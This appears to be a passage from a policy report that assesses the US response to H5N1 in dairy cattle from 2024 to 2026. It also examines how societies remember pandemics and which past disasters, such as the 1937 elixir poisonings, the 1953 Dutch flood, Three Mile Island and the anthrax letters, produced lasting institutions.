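H5N1 bird flu had probably been spreading in US dairy cattle for more than four months before anyone identified it in March 2024. The outbreak is a useful test of performance, the last of the five stages, because it began while the Biden administration's preparedness offices were open. It continued through the cuts of 2025 and was growing again in late 2026.

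### A bird virus in the udder

H5N1 is an influenza virus that kills most of the chickens it infects. Its current lineage appeared in farmed geese in China in 1996. Worldwide, about half of the people with confirmed infections have died, though doctors probably missed many mild cases. One branch of the virus reached North America in late 2021 and spread widely among wild birds, poultry and wild mammals.

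Scientists had rarely documented this type of influenza in cattle, so veterinarians had little reason to test for it when Texas cows began eating less and producing less milk. The virus mainly infects the udder, and *Dairy cows inoculated with highly pathogenic avian influenza virus H5N1* describes thick yellow milk containing large amounts of viral genetic material. Milking equipment could carry the virus from cow to cow, and splashes of milk could carry it into workers' eyes. But researchers still do not know exactly how it spreads between cows or neighbouring farms, according to Science's *Two years after it emerged, ‘cow flu’ is still circulating*.

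| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About November 2023 | The virus passes from wild birds to cattle |
| Late January 2024 | Veterinarians notice sick cows |
| March 25, 2024 | The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) confirms H5N1 in a Texas herd |
| April 4, 2024 | The CDC starts an emergency response, days after the first infection in a dairy worker |
| April 24, 2024 | USDA orders testing before milking cows cross state lines |
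| December 6, 2024 | USDA orders a national milk testing programme |
| July 2, 2025 | The CDC ends its emergency response |
| October 8, 2026 | Washington State reports its first infected herds |
| November 1, 2026 | A Washington dairy worker dies |

By late November 2026, the virus had infected more than 1,200 herds in 22 states, according to Hassanein's *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds* (2026). Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) reproduces a European count of 76 human cases of H5 bird flu in 13 states since April 2024. Of those infected, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to infected poultry farms. Three people died, all at higher risk because of age or other illness. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) notes that the Washington worker's death was the first after exposure to infected cattle.

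### How the virus got a head start

Nguyen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and interstate spread of highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1)*, used genetic sequences to estimate when the virus entered cattle. Influenza viruses collect mutations at a fairly steady rate, so the differences between two samples show roughly how long ago they shared an ancestor. The team sequenced viruses from 26 dairy farms in eight states and six poultry farms in three states, and placed them on a family tree with viruses from wild birds and other animals. They then checked the tree against interviews with farmers and records of cattle shipments.

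Nearly all the cattle viruses belonged to one branch, which suggests a single jump from wild birds. The jump most likely happened around November 10, 2023, with a 95% interval from October 4, 2023 to January 22, 2024. Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out that the virus reached cattle through an unsampled poultry flock. The virus from the first infected dairy worker fell outside the cattle branch, possibly because it came from an unsampled herd. A second genetic analysis, *The emergence and molecular evolution of H5N1 influenza viruses*, also dates the jump to late 2023.

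Shipping records show how the virus travelled so far. Farmers moved apparently healthy cows from Texas to Michigan and Ohio, and some later tested positive. By the time USDA announced the outbreak, it was much larger than the official count. *Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025* reports viral genetic material in 36% of shop-bought milk samples from April 13 to May 3, 2024, when officials had identified fewer than 0.1% of herds as infected. Dairies mix milk from many farms, so 36% of herds were not necessarily infected, but the result shows that officials were missing most of the outbreak.

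The April 2024 order required a negative test before milking cows could move to another state, but farmers had to test no more than 30 animals in a group. Suppose that 2% of a large shipment is infected and the test is perfect. The chance of finding at least one infected cow among 30 is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%,

so more than half of such shipments would pass. The order also did nothing about movements within a state. *A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle* simulated the spread of the virus through 35,974 herds, using certificates for interstate shipments, and estimated that the measures prevented an average of only about 175 reported outbreaks. USDA had confirmed 981 infected herds by May 2025, 762 of them in California, according to *Risk posed by the HPAI virus H5N1*.

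The milk testing programme was a better idea. Laboratories test pooled raw milk, which can reveal an infected herd even if no one has noticed a sick cow. The programme found new jumps from wild birds to cattle in Nevada and Arizona in early 2025 and another in Wisconsin that December. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus* reports that the Wisconsin herd showed no illness and had probably been infected for several weeks, much less than the four months the virus spread in cattle before it was first detected. But USDA did not order national testing until more than eight months after it confirmed the original outbreak.

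For a while it seemed that the outbreak might end. *CDC ends emergency response to H5N1 bird flu* (Goodman and Owermohle, 2025) reports that the CDC closed its emergency response because animal infections had declined and no human cases had been reported since February 2025. In early 2026, USDA's milk tests suggested that 16 of the 19 affected states had eliminated the virus. Ending the emergency response was reasonable on the evidence available, though that evidence depended on farms and workers reporting their infections.

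More than two years after scientists had traced the first wave to cattle shipments, the United States still had not reliably stopped the virus from spreading that way. Hogvet51's *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review* (2026) reproduces a USDA statement that cattle had probably brought the virus to Washington from Idaho, which had reported 66 infected herds that year. Washington had run more than 7,000 negative tests over two years, according to Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026), yet officials found its first infected herds only after the cows became ill. Within about four weeks, 43 of roughly 60 herds in two counties had the virus. It also reached an Oregon dairy, probably from Washington's Yakima valley (OPB, *Oregon reports its first human case of avian flu*, 2026).

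### The infections nobody counted

The official number of human cases is almost certainly too low. *Serologic Evidence of Recent Infection with Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5) Virus* (Mellis, Coyle and colleagues, 2024) looked for past infections in 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado in the summer of 2024. All of them had worked with recently infected herds, and none felt ill on the day they gave blood. A sample counted as positive only if two different tests found enough H5 antibodies. The laboratory also removed antibodies to ordinary flu that might have caused a false result.

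Eight workers, or 7%, tested positive (95% interval 3.6 to 13.1%). All eight had cleaned the milking parlour, compared with 38% of the other workers, which fits with infected milk being the main danger. Only one of the eight reported contact with cows known to be infected. Four remembered being ill, typically about five days before the virus was detected in their herd, so monitoring that begins after a herd tests positive would start too late for workers like them.

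The participants were volunteers and may not have been typical of dairy workers, and eight infections are too few to estimate risk precisely. Even so, the results suggest a large undercount. In Michigan, two of the 45 workers tested were positive. If the same rate held among the 306 exposed workers that *Notes from the Field* counted in the state by late May 2024, about 14 were infected, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 45. Michigan has confirmed two cases linked to dairy cattle during the entire outbreak.

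Better outreach could probably have found more infections. During a poultry outbreak in Colorado in July 2024, multilingual teams screened 663 workers, tested the 109 who had symptoms and agreed to a test, and found nine infections, according to *Cluster of Influenza A(H5) Cases Associated with Poultry Exposure at Two Facilities*. CDC's *A(H5) Bird Flu Surveillance and Human Monitoring* (2026) reports that at least 4,900 people were monitored but only 156 were tested between late September 2025 and August 1, 2026. The gap does not prove neglect, because fewer of those people may have been ill. But the United Farm Workers union told Hassanein that officials were undercounting cases in Washington and that immigration enforcement was keeping workers away from health services.

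### Compared with early 2020

Officials took longer to detect H5N1 in cattle than Chinese doctors took to notice COVID-19. The doctors noticed it in December 2019, probably within about two months of the first human infections. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because sick people go to hospital and almost nobody was looking for flu in cows. But even after veterinarians noticed sick animals, they and the laboratories took about eight weeks to identify the cause.

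Laboratories were much better prepared to test people for bird flu than they had been for COVID-19. In February 2020, the CDC sent out faulty test kits, and for weeks the country could test very few patients. In 2024, public health laboratories already had a working test for H5 viruses. But many people who needed a test never got one. Officials mostly tested workers who reported symptoms, and workers had reasons not to report them, such as the risk of losing pay or their jobs.

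Data sharing was disappointingly slow. Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence within two weeks of China's first report to WHO, but USDA took almost four weeks after confirming the cattle outbreak to release a large set of sequences. STAT reported that outside scientists immediately saw signs that the virus had jumped to cattle in late 2023 and spread widely undetected. The assembled genomes that most researchers use then appeared an average of 41 days after USDA's raw data. *Nextstrain automates real-time phylodynamic analysis of open data* describes how a laboratory at Scripps Research wrote software to assemble the genomes itself, which let others track the outbreak sooner.

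The delays continued in 2026. USDA finished sequencing the Washington virus on October 8 but did not publish its explanation of the virus's origin until November 4. *First US bird flu death in a year* (James, 2026) found that county and state websites gave different numbers of human cases. The CDC's detailed update on November 23 was its first major one since June, according to Avian Flu Diary. On December 1, European officials noted that nobody had released details of how a second Oregon patient, reported on November 25, had become infected.

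<br>

Workers were also poorly protected. Hospitals ran short of masks in 2020, whereas in 2024 it was hard to get suitable equipment to farms and persuade people to wear it. Only 21% of the workers Mellis and colleagues interviewed had used a respirator after the cows fell ill, and 37% had used safety goggles. Both are uncomfortable in a hot, wet milking parlour, and goggles can make it hard to see around large animals. Most of the interviews were in Spanish, so safety advice in English would have missed many of the people at greatest risk. Meatpacking workers had faced similar problems with COVID-19 in 2020.

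Vaccine readiness was the clearest improvement. No COVID-19 vaccine existed when that virus appeared, but scientists had been making H5 vaccines for years, and some of the stored vaccine strains still matched the cattle virus reasonably well. In 2024 the US government had manufacturers prepare about 4.8 million doses. It did not offer them to farm workers, while Finland began vaccinating people at high risk that summer. The United States later lost some of its advantage when HHS cancelled Moderna's H5 vaccine contract. Several cattle vaccines were still in field trials or awaiting approval in November 2026, when state agriculture officials warned USDA that the virus could become permanently established in dairy herds.

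Authority was a harder problem than in 2020, when state officials could close businesses and order quarantines. USDA controls the movement of cattle between states, while states handle most other matters on farms. The CDC is responsible for human health but normally needs a state's invitation and the farmer's cooperation to investigate on a farm. In Michigan, 20 of the first 23 affected dairies gave officials lists of exposed workers, which is a good result for voluntary cooperation. Cooperation was weaker where farmers had to volunteer for regular testing. According to USDA (2026), only 100 herds were enrolled in a program that tests milk weekly in February 2026. That is about 0.3% of the herds in the transmission model.

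Much of what went better in 2024 had little to do with COVID-19. Laboratories had H5 tests and vaccine strains because governments had feared this virus since the 2000s. COVID-19 did leave behind more sequencing capacity and a wastewater network that could detect H5 viruses, and the White House pandemic office coordinated the agencies. But officials repeated several mistakes from 2020. They looked too narrowly for infections, shared information late and did too little for low-paid workers who could not do their jobs from home. Those mistakes began under an administration that wanted to strengthen preparedness, so the later cuts cannot explain them.

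### Was it a good response or a lucky result?

The case for the response is that it protected the public. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reports no known spread between people in the United States and still rates the risk to the general public as low. Pasteurisation, which American dairies had used for generations, kills the virus, and FDA tests of pasteurised milk in 2024 found viral fragments but no live virus. Workers who tested positive could get the antiviral drug oseltamivir. When Oregon reported a mild case in November 2026, a state health official called it "evidence that the surveillance and response system we have in place is working" (Herriman, 2026, *Oregon reports its first human bird flu case of 2026*). Officials had tested the patient, treated them quickly and offered the drug to their household.

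This defence is right about pasteurisation and about individual patients. It is less convincing about why there was no pandemic, because the virus spread poorly between people regardless of the response. The virus also caused mostly mild illness in American workers. About 4% of confirmed US patients died, compared with about half worldwide, although better detection of mild cases may explain some of the difference.

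The virus also had many chances to mutate. In their first cattle samples, Nguyen and colleagues found mutations associated with adaptation to mammals, including one present in about a third of the virus in a single animal. Most of these mutations stayed rare in samples collected up to October 2024, but some other changes became more common. Scientists don't know how close any of these changes brought the virus to spreading between people.

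A good result is weak evidence of a good response. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected herd has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a pandemic virus. With 1,200 infected herds, the total chance is about 1.2%. Halving the number of infected herds would cut it to 0.6%, which would be very valuable given the harm a pandemic can do. But the chance of no pandemic would be about 99% either way, so the result would tell us little about whether the government had been careful.

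It is fairer to judge the response by how it would have worked against a virus that did spread between people. If infections had doubled every week, each one would have become 256 in the eight weeks between the first sick cows and the diagnosis. Severe illness in people would probably have drawn attention sooner than the illness in cows did, but the later problems, such as missed mild infections and slow data, would have mattered much more. The United States had better tools against H5N1 than against COVID-19 but used them too slowly, so it deserves only partial credit for its performance.

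Outbreaks in people support the same conclusion. With mpox, as with H5N1, a vaccine existed but took far too long to reach many of the people who needed it. In 2026, the same Ebola virus reached two neighbouring countries, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the response from those of the virus. Uganda quickly stopped the outbreak, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its government for doing so. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, WHO counted 2,124 confirmed cases by July 15, and the number had grown almost sixfold by early December. Fighting and a much larger initial outbreak made the Congolese response far harder, so skill alone does not explain the difference. But Uganda had dealt with several Ebola outbreaks before, and recent practice against the same kind of disease probably helped it more than the experience of COVID-19 did.

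## Do societies forget pandemics?

Uganda's health workers had fought Ebola recently enough to remember how to do it, but pandemics as bad as COVID-19 are much rarer. A popular explanation for poor preparation is that each generation forgets what an earlier one went through. *Remembering COVID-19* (Hirst, 2020) argued that society would have been better prepared for the virus if it had vividly remembered the 1918 influenza pandemic. That pandemic killed at least 50 million people and is the standard example of a disaster that the public forgot.

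### The missing influenza

The American historian Alfred Crosby made the argument famous in a 1976 book, reissued in 1989 as *America's Forgotten Pandemic*. In its chapter *An Inquiry into the Peculiarities of Human Memory*, Crosby (2003) wrote that the 1918 flu had never inspired awe, even though every technologically advanced country that was not in chaos that year had published statistics on it. According to Rockefeller University (2002), he found that memoirs and autobiographies discussed the epidemic, but literature and standard American history textbooks hardly ever did. He thought the average college graduate born since 1918 knew more about the Black Death than about the 1918 flu.

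In 1924 *Encyclopædia Britannica* published a 1,300-page history of the century so far that never mentioned the 1918 flu pandemic, according to Scientific American's *The 1918 Flu Faded in Our Collective Memory*. *Digital technology is helping us memorialise the pandemic* (City St George's, 2022) notes that Europe and North America have no memorials to the flu from the period. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the Reciprocal Relationship between Past, Present, and Future*, Liu (2022) reports surveys in 24 societies that asked people to name the most important events in world history. The First World War was among the most common answers, but the 1918 flu made no society's top ten. The only epidemic on any of the lists was HIV, in one society.

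*The Re-appearing Shadow of 1918* (Phillips, 2004) lists the usual explanations for why the 1918 flu was forgotten. The First World War overshadowed it, it passed quickly and killed hardly anyone famous, and influenza seemed too ordinary a disease to have caused so many deaths. Most of the deaths occurred within a 13-week period, according to *On plague memory (again)* (Spinney, 2020). The psychologist James Wertsch told Scientific American that people remember the past through stories. The war had heroes and villains, but the flu had no clear origin and ended before anyone understood it.

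The medical historian Mark Honigsbaum adds that most of the deaths happened at home, and that they occurred in every social group, so nobody had a particular grievance. AIDS, by contrast, affected people whom churches and schools were turning away, and their friends' grief became anger and then a political movement. The AIDS Memorial Quilt now has nearly 50,000 panels. But even that memory may not last. Hirst thinks younger gay men no longer fully appreciate the fear their elders felt.

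Phillips also blames historians. In the 1920s they mostly wrote about politics, and the leading ones lived in Europe and North America, where the flu killed a smaller share of people than elsewhere. Historians of medicine preferred to write about its successes. Some of society's apparent forgetting may therefore reflect what historians chose to write about.

### What families remembered

Crosby himself argued that for the millions who lost someone, the flu was a turning point in their lives. The historian Guy Beiner has studied this gap between private and public memory for about two decades. A newspaper presented Beiner's *A global calamity the world forgot* (2007) as a case of "worldwide amnesia", but he now thinks people did not simply forget.

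In *Reflections on the Past, Present, and Future of Pandemic Memory*, Beiner summarises the conclusions of *Pandemic Re-Awakenings*, a collection he edited. He distinguishes two kinds of forgetting, both of which leave some memory intact. In "social forgetting", the event goes unmentioned in public, but families and local communities still remember it. In "cultural forgetting", artists and writers depict the event, but their work stays outside the canon that most people know.

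The balance between public and private memory varied by country. *Entre el olvido y el recuerdo de la pandemia de gripe* (Porras, 2023), a review of the collection, reports that the flu had a larger place in official memory in the Netherlands than in Belgium, where the war dominated. Belgians still remembered the flu privately, as became clear during the 2009 flu pandemic. In the Soviet Union, famine, civil war and other diseases obscured even individual memories.

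These memories return when a new disease appears. English Wikipedia's page on the 1918 flu had more than 8.2 million views in March 2020, nearly 60 times its previous monthly record. Sometimes people remembered a pandemic but chose not to discuss it. When a new influenza spread in 1957, an English publisher postponed a history of the 1918 pandemic because it did not want to frighten readers.

The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 left even less trace. *Revisiting the 1957 and 1968 influenza pandemics* (Honigsbaum, 2020) estimates that the first killed more than a million people worldwide, including 20,000 in Britain and 80,000 in the United States. Nautilus puts the American toll at 116,000. The second killed between one and four million. Yet few schools closed in 1968, and in October 1957, as British deaths peaked at about 600 a week, the news was mostly about Sputnik and a fire at the Windscale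 nuclear reactor. Officials thought quarantine was impractical and relied on vaccines, which arrived too late both times.

*Reconstruction of the Discourse on Influenza During Pandemics Between 1889 and 1980* reports that neither pandemic was deadlier in Switzerland than a bad seasonal flu. People barely noticed these two pandemics and so had little to forget, which makes them poor guides to how long anyone will remember COVID-19, which disrupted nearly everyone's life.

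### How long floods kept people from the river

Monuments and surveys show what people say about the past, but not whether it affects what they do. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied behaviour instead, by measuring how high 1,293 Czech towns and villages stood above the nearest watercourse. Each was founded in the 25 years before or the 50 years after one of seven extreme floods that occurred between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. If people learn from a flood, settlements founded after it should stand on higher ground than those founded before it.

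New settlements founded in the first 25 years after a flood stood higher above the water than those founded in the 25 years before it, but those founded in the next 25 years were back near the old height. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the data better than a straight line (p = 0.015), and heights showed no further trend over the following two generations. Fanta and colleagues conclude that people stay cautious only while eyewitnesses are alive.

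They did not measure memory directly, and other explanations are possible. People needed water every day, and later founders may have remembered the floods but accepted the risk, especially once population growth had used up the safer land. They also compared periods that were each 25 years long, so caution may have lasted noticeably less or more than the 25 years they estimated.

The comparison group is also a problem, because new settlements moved uphill even more in the rest of the Czech lands than in the Vltava basin. The researchers reply that many of the floods hit much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves them without an unflooded region for comparison.

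Physical reminders may make memories last longer. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* describes 16 floods. Only one survived in public memory, possibly because German towns marked its height on prominent buildings.

### Remembering COVID-19 differently

People who lived through the same pandemic can also remember it in conflicting ways. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, studied this in 10,776 people from 11 countries. In late 2022, they first asked 1,644 German adults to recall the answers they had given to questions about the pandemic during its first year.

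Vaccinated people remembered rating their chance of infection 4.30 on a seven-point scale, but they had rated it 3.68. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated, the more they overestimated their earlier rating. Among unvaccinated people, those who identified more strongly with being unvaccinated remembered seeing less risk. Recalled risk was closely related to what people thought in 2022, but had no clear relationship with their original ratings.

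The researchers then tested whether people could remember more accurately if they tried. In a study of 3,105 Germans and Austrians, neither a small lottery prize for accuracy nor a warning about biased memory made a significant difference. In another, the chance of winning €25 made 906 vaccinated Germans more accurate on several questions, so they must still have had some of the memory. Some bias remained, and the prize had no clear effect on their answers to a neutral question about what time of day they had taken the earlier survey.

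The last study asked 5,121 people in ten countries how they judged the pandemic response. The share who wanted to punish politicians for their handling of it ranged from 19% in Sweden to 49% in Mexico, and the share who wanted to punish scientists ranged from 12% in Sweden to 27% in Italy. The share who intended to follow the rules in a future pandemic ranged from 49% in Japan to 84% in Mexico. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) gives 64% for the United States. These figures count every answer above the middle of the scale, so they include fairly mild opinions.

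In all ten countries, people who thought the measures had been less appropriate were more eager to punish those responsible. In every country except Japan, they were also less willing to follow rules next time, with correlations ranging from 0.18 in Mexico to 0.56 in Germany.

Biased memory may not cause any of this, since anger about past policies could instead distort people's memories. The ten-country study had no earlier answers from the same people, so it compared their guesses about public opinion in 2020 with a survey from that year. Mexicans were the most eager to punish politicians but also the most willing to follow future rules, so a country can be angry without widespread defiance. The surveys date from 2022 and 2023, and feelings may have changed since.

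### Does forgetting explain weak preparedness?

Memory problems can weaken preparedness because people do not know what happened, because they know but avoid the subject, or because they disagree about it. The first explanation does not fit COVID-19. *Collective events and individual affect shape autobiographical memory* describes a study in which people were asked in 2022 to rate and date the biggest news stories of each month of 2020. Participants remembered the COVID-19 news of March better than the rest and dated it more accurately.

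The cuts also came too soon for forgetting to explain them. England ended its sewage programme in March 2022, and Congress was cancelling unspent pandemic money by June 2023. Even if the flood study is right that caution lasts only a generation, forgetting would have taken decades longer. Downs's attention cycle fits better, because people can lose interest in something they still remember.

Avoidance partly explains why societies forget pandemics. After 1918, doctors had reason to be ashamed of how little they could do. Spinney quotes the historian Wilfried Witte: "Politicians and doctors had no interest in building a monument to influenza." COVID-19 has had more public recognition. In May 2022 President Biden issued a proclamation in memory of a million American dead, and a memorial wall in the United Kingdom had 180,000 red hearts, one for each British victim at the time. But when Honigsbaum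 described the wall in *Why we don't remember pandemics*, the British government had not yet officially approved it. He also noted disagreement about how to remember the pandemic and whose voices should come first.

COVID-19 is best described as a case of conflicting memories, at least in the United States, where each party has acted on its own account of what went wrong. Wertsch and his colleague Henry Roediger suspect that political division makes individuals' memories more vivid. If so, people may remember the pandemic clearly for decades and still not agree on how to prepare for another. Memorials can do little to resolve that disagreement, because they can bring people together in mourning only by leaving open what governments should have done.

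Better memory would help in some cases. Beiner cites an argument that New Zealand prepared well for COVID-19 because it remembered the failures of 1918, though its isolation also made it easier to keep the virus out. But people can draw the wrong lesson from an event they remember well. In January 2020 Flemish media mostly compared the new virus with SARS, which was reassuring, according to *Thinking Through Historical Analogies*. In 1976 fear of another 1918 led the United States to vaccinate more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely.

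### What institutions can remember

Specialists can prepare for a repeat of a past disaster even when most people rarely think about it. In 1941, when memory of the 1918 flu had largely disappeared from American public life, the US military feared a repeat among its troops. It set up a Commission on Influenza and made a vaccine a priority, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006). Researchers completed the first successful large vaccine trials two years later. Porras credits the experience of 1918 with encouraging WHO to create its influenza programme, whose laboratories still track new strains and help decide what goes into each year's vaccine.

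Rules can also outlast people's memory of why they exist. Hirst gives the example of San Francisco, where the 1906 earthquake led to substantial changes in the city's design. Those changes still affect people who know little about the earthquake.

Institutions need records, drills and experienced staff to remember well, but each has limits. Records from the time are the best protection against biased memory. Sprengholz and colleagues could detect the bias only because they had people's original answers. But records can preserve a mistaken assumption, as Britain's influenza plans did. Drills reveal problems but do not fix them, as Britain found after Exercise Cygnus.

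Experienced staff know which parts of a plan failed last time, and much of that knowledge is never written down. When the CDC recently lost staff, it may therefore also have lost practical knowledge of COVID-19 that its archives cannot replace.

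## Which disasters did produce lasting institutions, and what set them apart?

Institutions can preserve a lesson after the public has forgotten it, but many disasters don't lead to new institutions. People who expect warning shots to work usually point to disasters that did, such as the poisonings that led to modern American drug law. These disasters killed far fewer people than COVID-19, and one killed nobody.

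### Two drug disasters

By the 1930s the American food and drug law of 1906 was badly out of date. FDA officials exhibited harmful products that were still legal, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed people who drank it. A bill to replace the law still stalled in Congress for five years. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had not acted.

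That autumn a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, as a syrup that children would take. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and did not test the result. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) counts 105 deaths among patients. The old law did not require safety tests, and the FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the outcry got the new bill through Congress and changed its drug provisions. The law, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938, required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

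Few reforms have such clear evidence of preventing a second disaster as the 1938 Act. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, already popular in Europe, in the United States. The Act put the burden of proof on the company, so Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, could hold up the application while she kept asking for better safety data. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where it was not on sale but some doctors had handed out samples.

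Thalidomide then led to a stronger American law, although the country had mostly escaped the harm. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. They required companies to prove that new drugs worked, which had little to do with what went wrong with thalidomide. The amendments have lasted for decades, even though some economists think they did more harm than good by delaying useful drugs.

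*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a common "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with regulation. Both drug laws fit that story, but in each case the disaster revived an existing bill.

### The flood behind the Delta Works

On the night of January 31, 1953, a storm and a high spring tide broke through dikes in the Netherlands and drowned 1,836 people. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water agency, had warned since the 1930s that the dikes in the southwest were too low. His superiors ignored him, so he wrote under the name "Dr. Cassandra". Two days before the flood, a commission he served on published a plan to dam several sea inlets, according to *The history of the Delta Works* by the Watersnoodmuseum, a Dutch museum about the disaster.

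The government appointed a Delta Committee within 20 days and made van Veen its secretary. Builders started on the first barrier within a year, while parliament took about five years to approve the whole plan. Kruizinga and Lewis (2018), in *How High is High Enough?*, used the committee's records to show how it chose the height of the new defences. The mathematician David van Dantzig wanted the height that would cost the country least overall. In simplified form, he looked for the extra height *X* that minimises

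*I*(*X*) + *p*(*X*) × *W* / *δ*,

where *I* is the cost of building, *p* is the yearly chance of a flood, *W* is the damage a flood would do and *δ* is the discount rate. For the crowded west of the country, his team recommended defences of 6 to 6.5 metres above sea level, which only a storm with a 1 in 125,000 chance per year would overtop.

Other members replied that nobody could know interest rates so far ahead, and that it was unfair to protect rich areas better than poor ones. The committee settled on about 5 metres, for a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, largely because members thought taxpayers would accept the cost. The members left their disagreements out of the report because the chairman, August Maris, warned that memories of the flood would fade. The minister then told parliament that the plan was economically optimal, although the committee had rejected the calculation that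 might have supported that claim.

The tactic worked, and later governments completed the original plan in 1986 and added two more barriers in 1997. In 2018 the Netherlands had to close all its storm surge barriers at once for the first time, and it did so again in 2023. Delta Programme (2018) describes the 1953 flood as the last flood disaster in the country to cause deaths. Hiding uncertainty is still a risky way to win support. No storm has yet exposed the Delta Committee's compromise, but American officials lost trust when events contradicted what they had said about COVID-19 vaccines.

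### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. People nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Researchers found no detectable effects on health.

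Utility executives formed an oversight committee in April, according to a National Academies document, and by August they were discussing a new safety institute with federal officials (Mattson, 1979). They had already started, then, when a presidential commission told the industry in October to police its own standards. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. Around 2010, a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. Some were full-time inspectors and others were on loan from rival utilities. INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and revealed the grades to all the chief executives in a private meeting, where the head of any company with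 a 4 had to explain it. Sites with good grades paid lower premiums to the industry's own insurer, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost that insurance. In 1988, INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant, where inspectors had reported staff sleeping on duty, helped force out several top executives.

American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. The improvement is not all due to INPO, because the federal regulator also became stricter and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. Critics doubt that INPO can be tough enough on the industry that funds it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and federal inspectors had missed the damage.

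The utilities cooperated because one more accident anywhere could have ruined them all. The oil spill commission thought oil companies would find cooperation harder, since there are many more of them and they have more technical secrets to protect. But nuclear utilities had also kept to themselves before the 1979 accident, which made them aware of an interest they already shared.

A single powerful owner can avoid this problem. In 1963 the US Navy lost the submarine *Thresher* and the 129 people aboard. Within 54 days it set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since.

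### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for a disease that hardly anyone caught. In 2003 President Bush proposed Project BioShield, under which the government could promise to buy a medical countermeasure years before it was ready.

Bush wanted permanent funding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Congress instead approved an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion for the ten years to fiscal 2013, so that companies would not have to rely on a new vote every year.

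The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* reports that later Congresses cancelled or moved $2.291 billion of the BioShield money, or 41%. They cancelled only $25 million outright. They moved about $1.8 billion to BARDA for earlier stages of countermeasure development, and the rest to basic research and pandemic flu. Most of the $2.291 billion therefore still went to related work, but not to the guaranteed purchases Congress had promised.

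BioShield's first big contract also failed. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $879 million, but it missed a deadline and the government ended the contract in 2006. Since the contract paid mainly on delivery, VaxGen kept only about $2 million. By 2014 BioShield had spent or committed $3.3 billion, mostly on products against anthrax, smallpox and botulism.

BioShield continued after its advance appropriation ended, though its annual funding started at only $255 million. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), from the HHS office that includes BARDA, puts the fiscal 2026 budget at $850 million. That is more than the $560 million a year Congress originally planned, but somewhat less after adjusting for inflation. The programme has supported 39 products, 27 of which it has delivered to the national stockpile or bought for manufacturers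 to store. It has not been tested by another anthrax attack, but doctors have used its smallpox vaccine and drugs against mpox, a related disease.

### Three countries after SARS and MERS

Earlier outbreaks are a closer comparison, because several countries had to apply what they had learned to COVID-19.

SARS exposed weaknesses in Taiwan's main disease control institutions, a law and a national agency that were both in place by 1999, four years before SARS arrived. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* gives a toll of 668 likely cases and 181 deaths, while WHO's final count, which left out many cases that laboratories had not confirmed, was 346 cases and 37 deaths. Some travellers hid where they had been to avoid quarantine, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*. Taiwan revised the law and opened a permanent health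 command centre in 2004. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) describes how the law divides the country into disease control regions and provides for a central body to direct the agencies involved.

On December 31, 2019, Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. It activated its epidemic command centre on January 20, a day before its first imported case, according to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*. *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* counts more than 100 measures in the first 50 days, from border checks to distributing masks. Taiwan's vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had served as health minister during the SARS outbreak.

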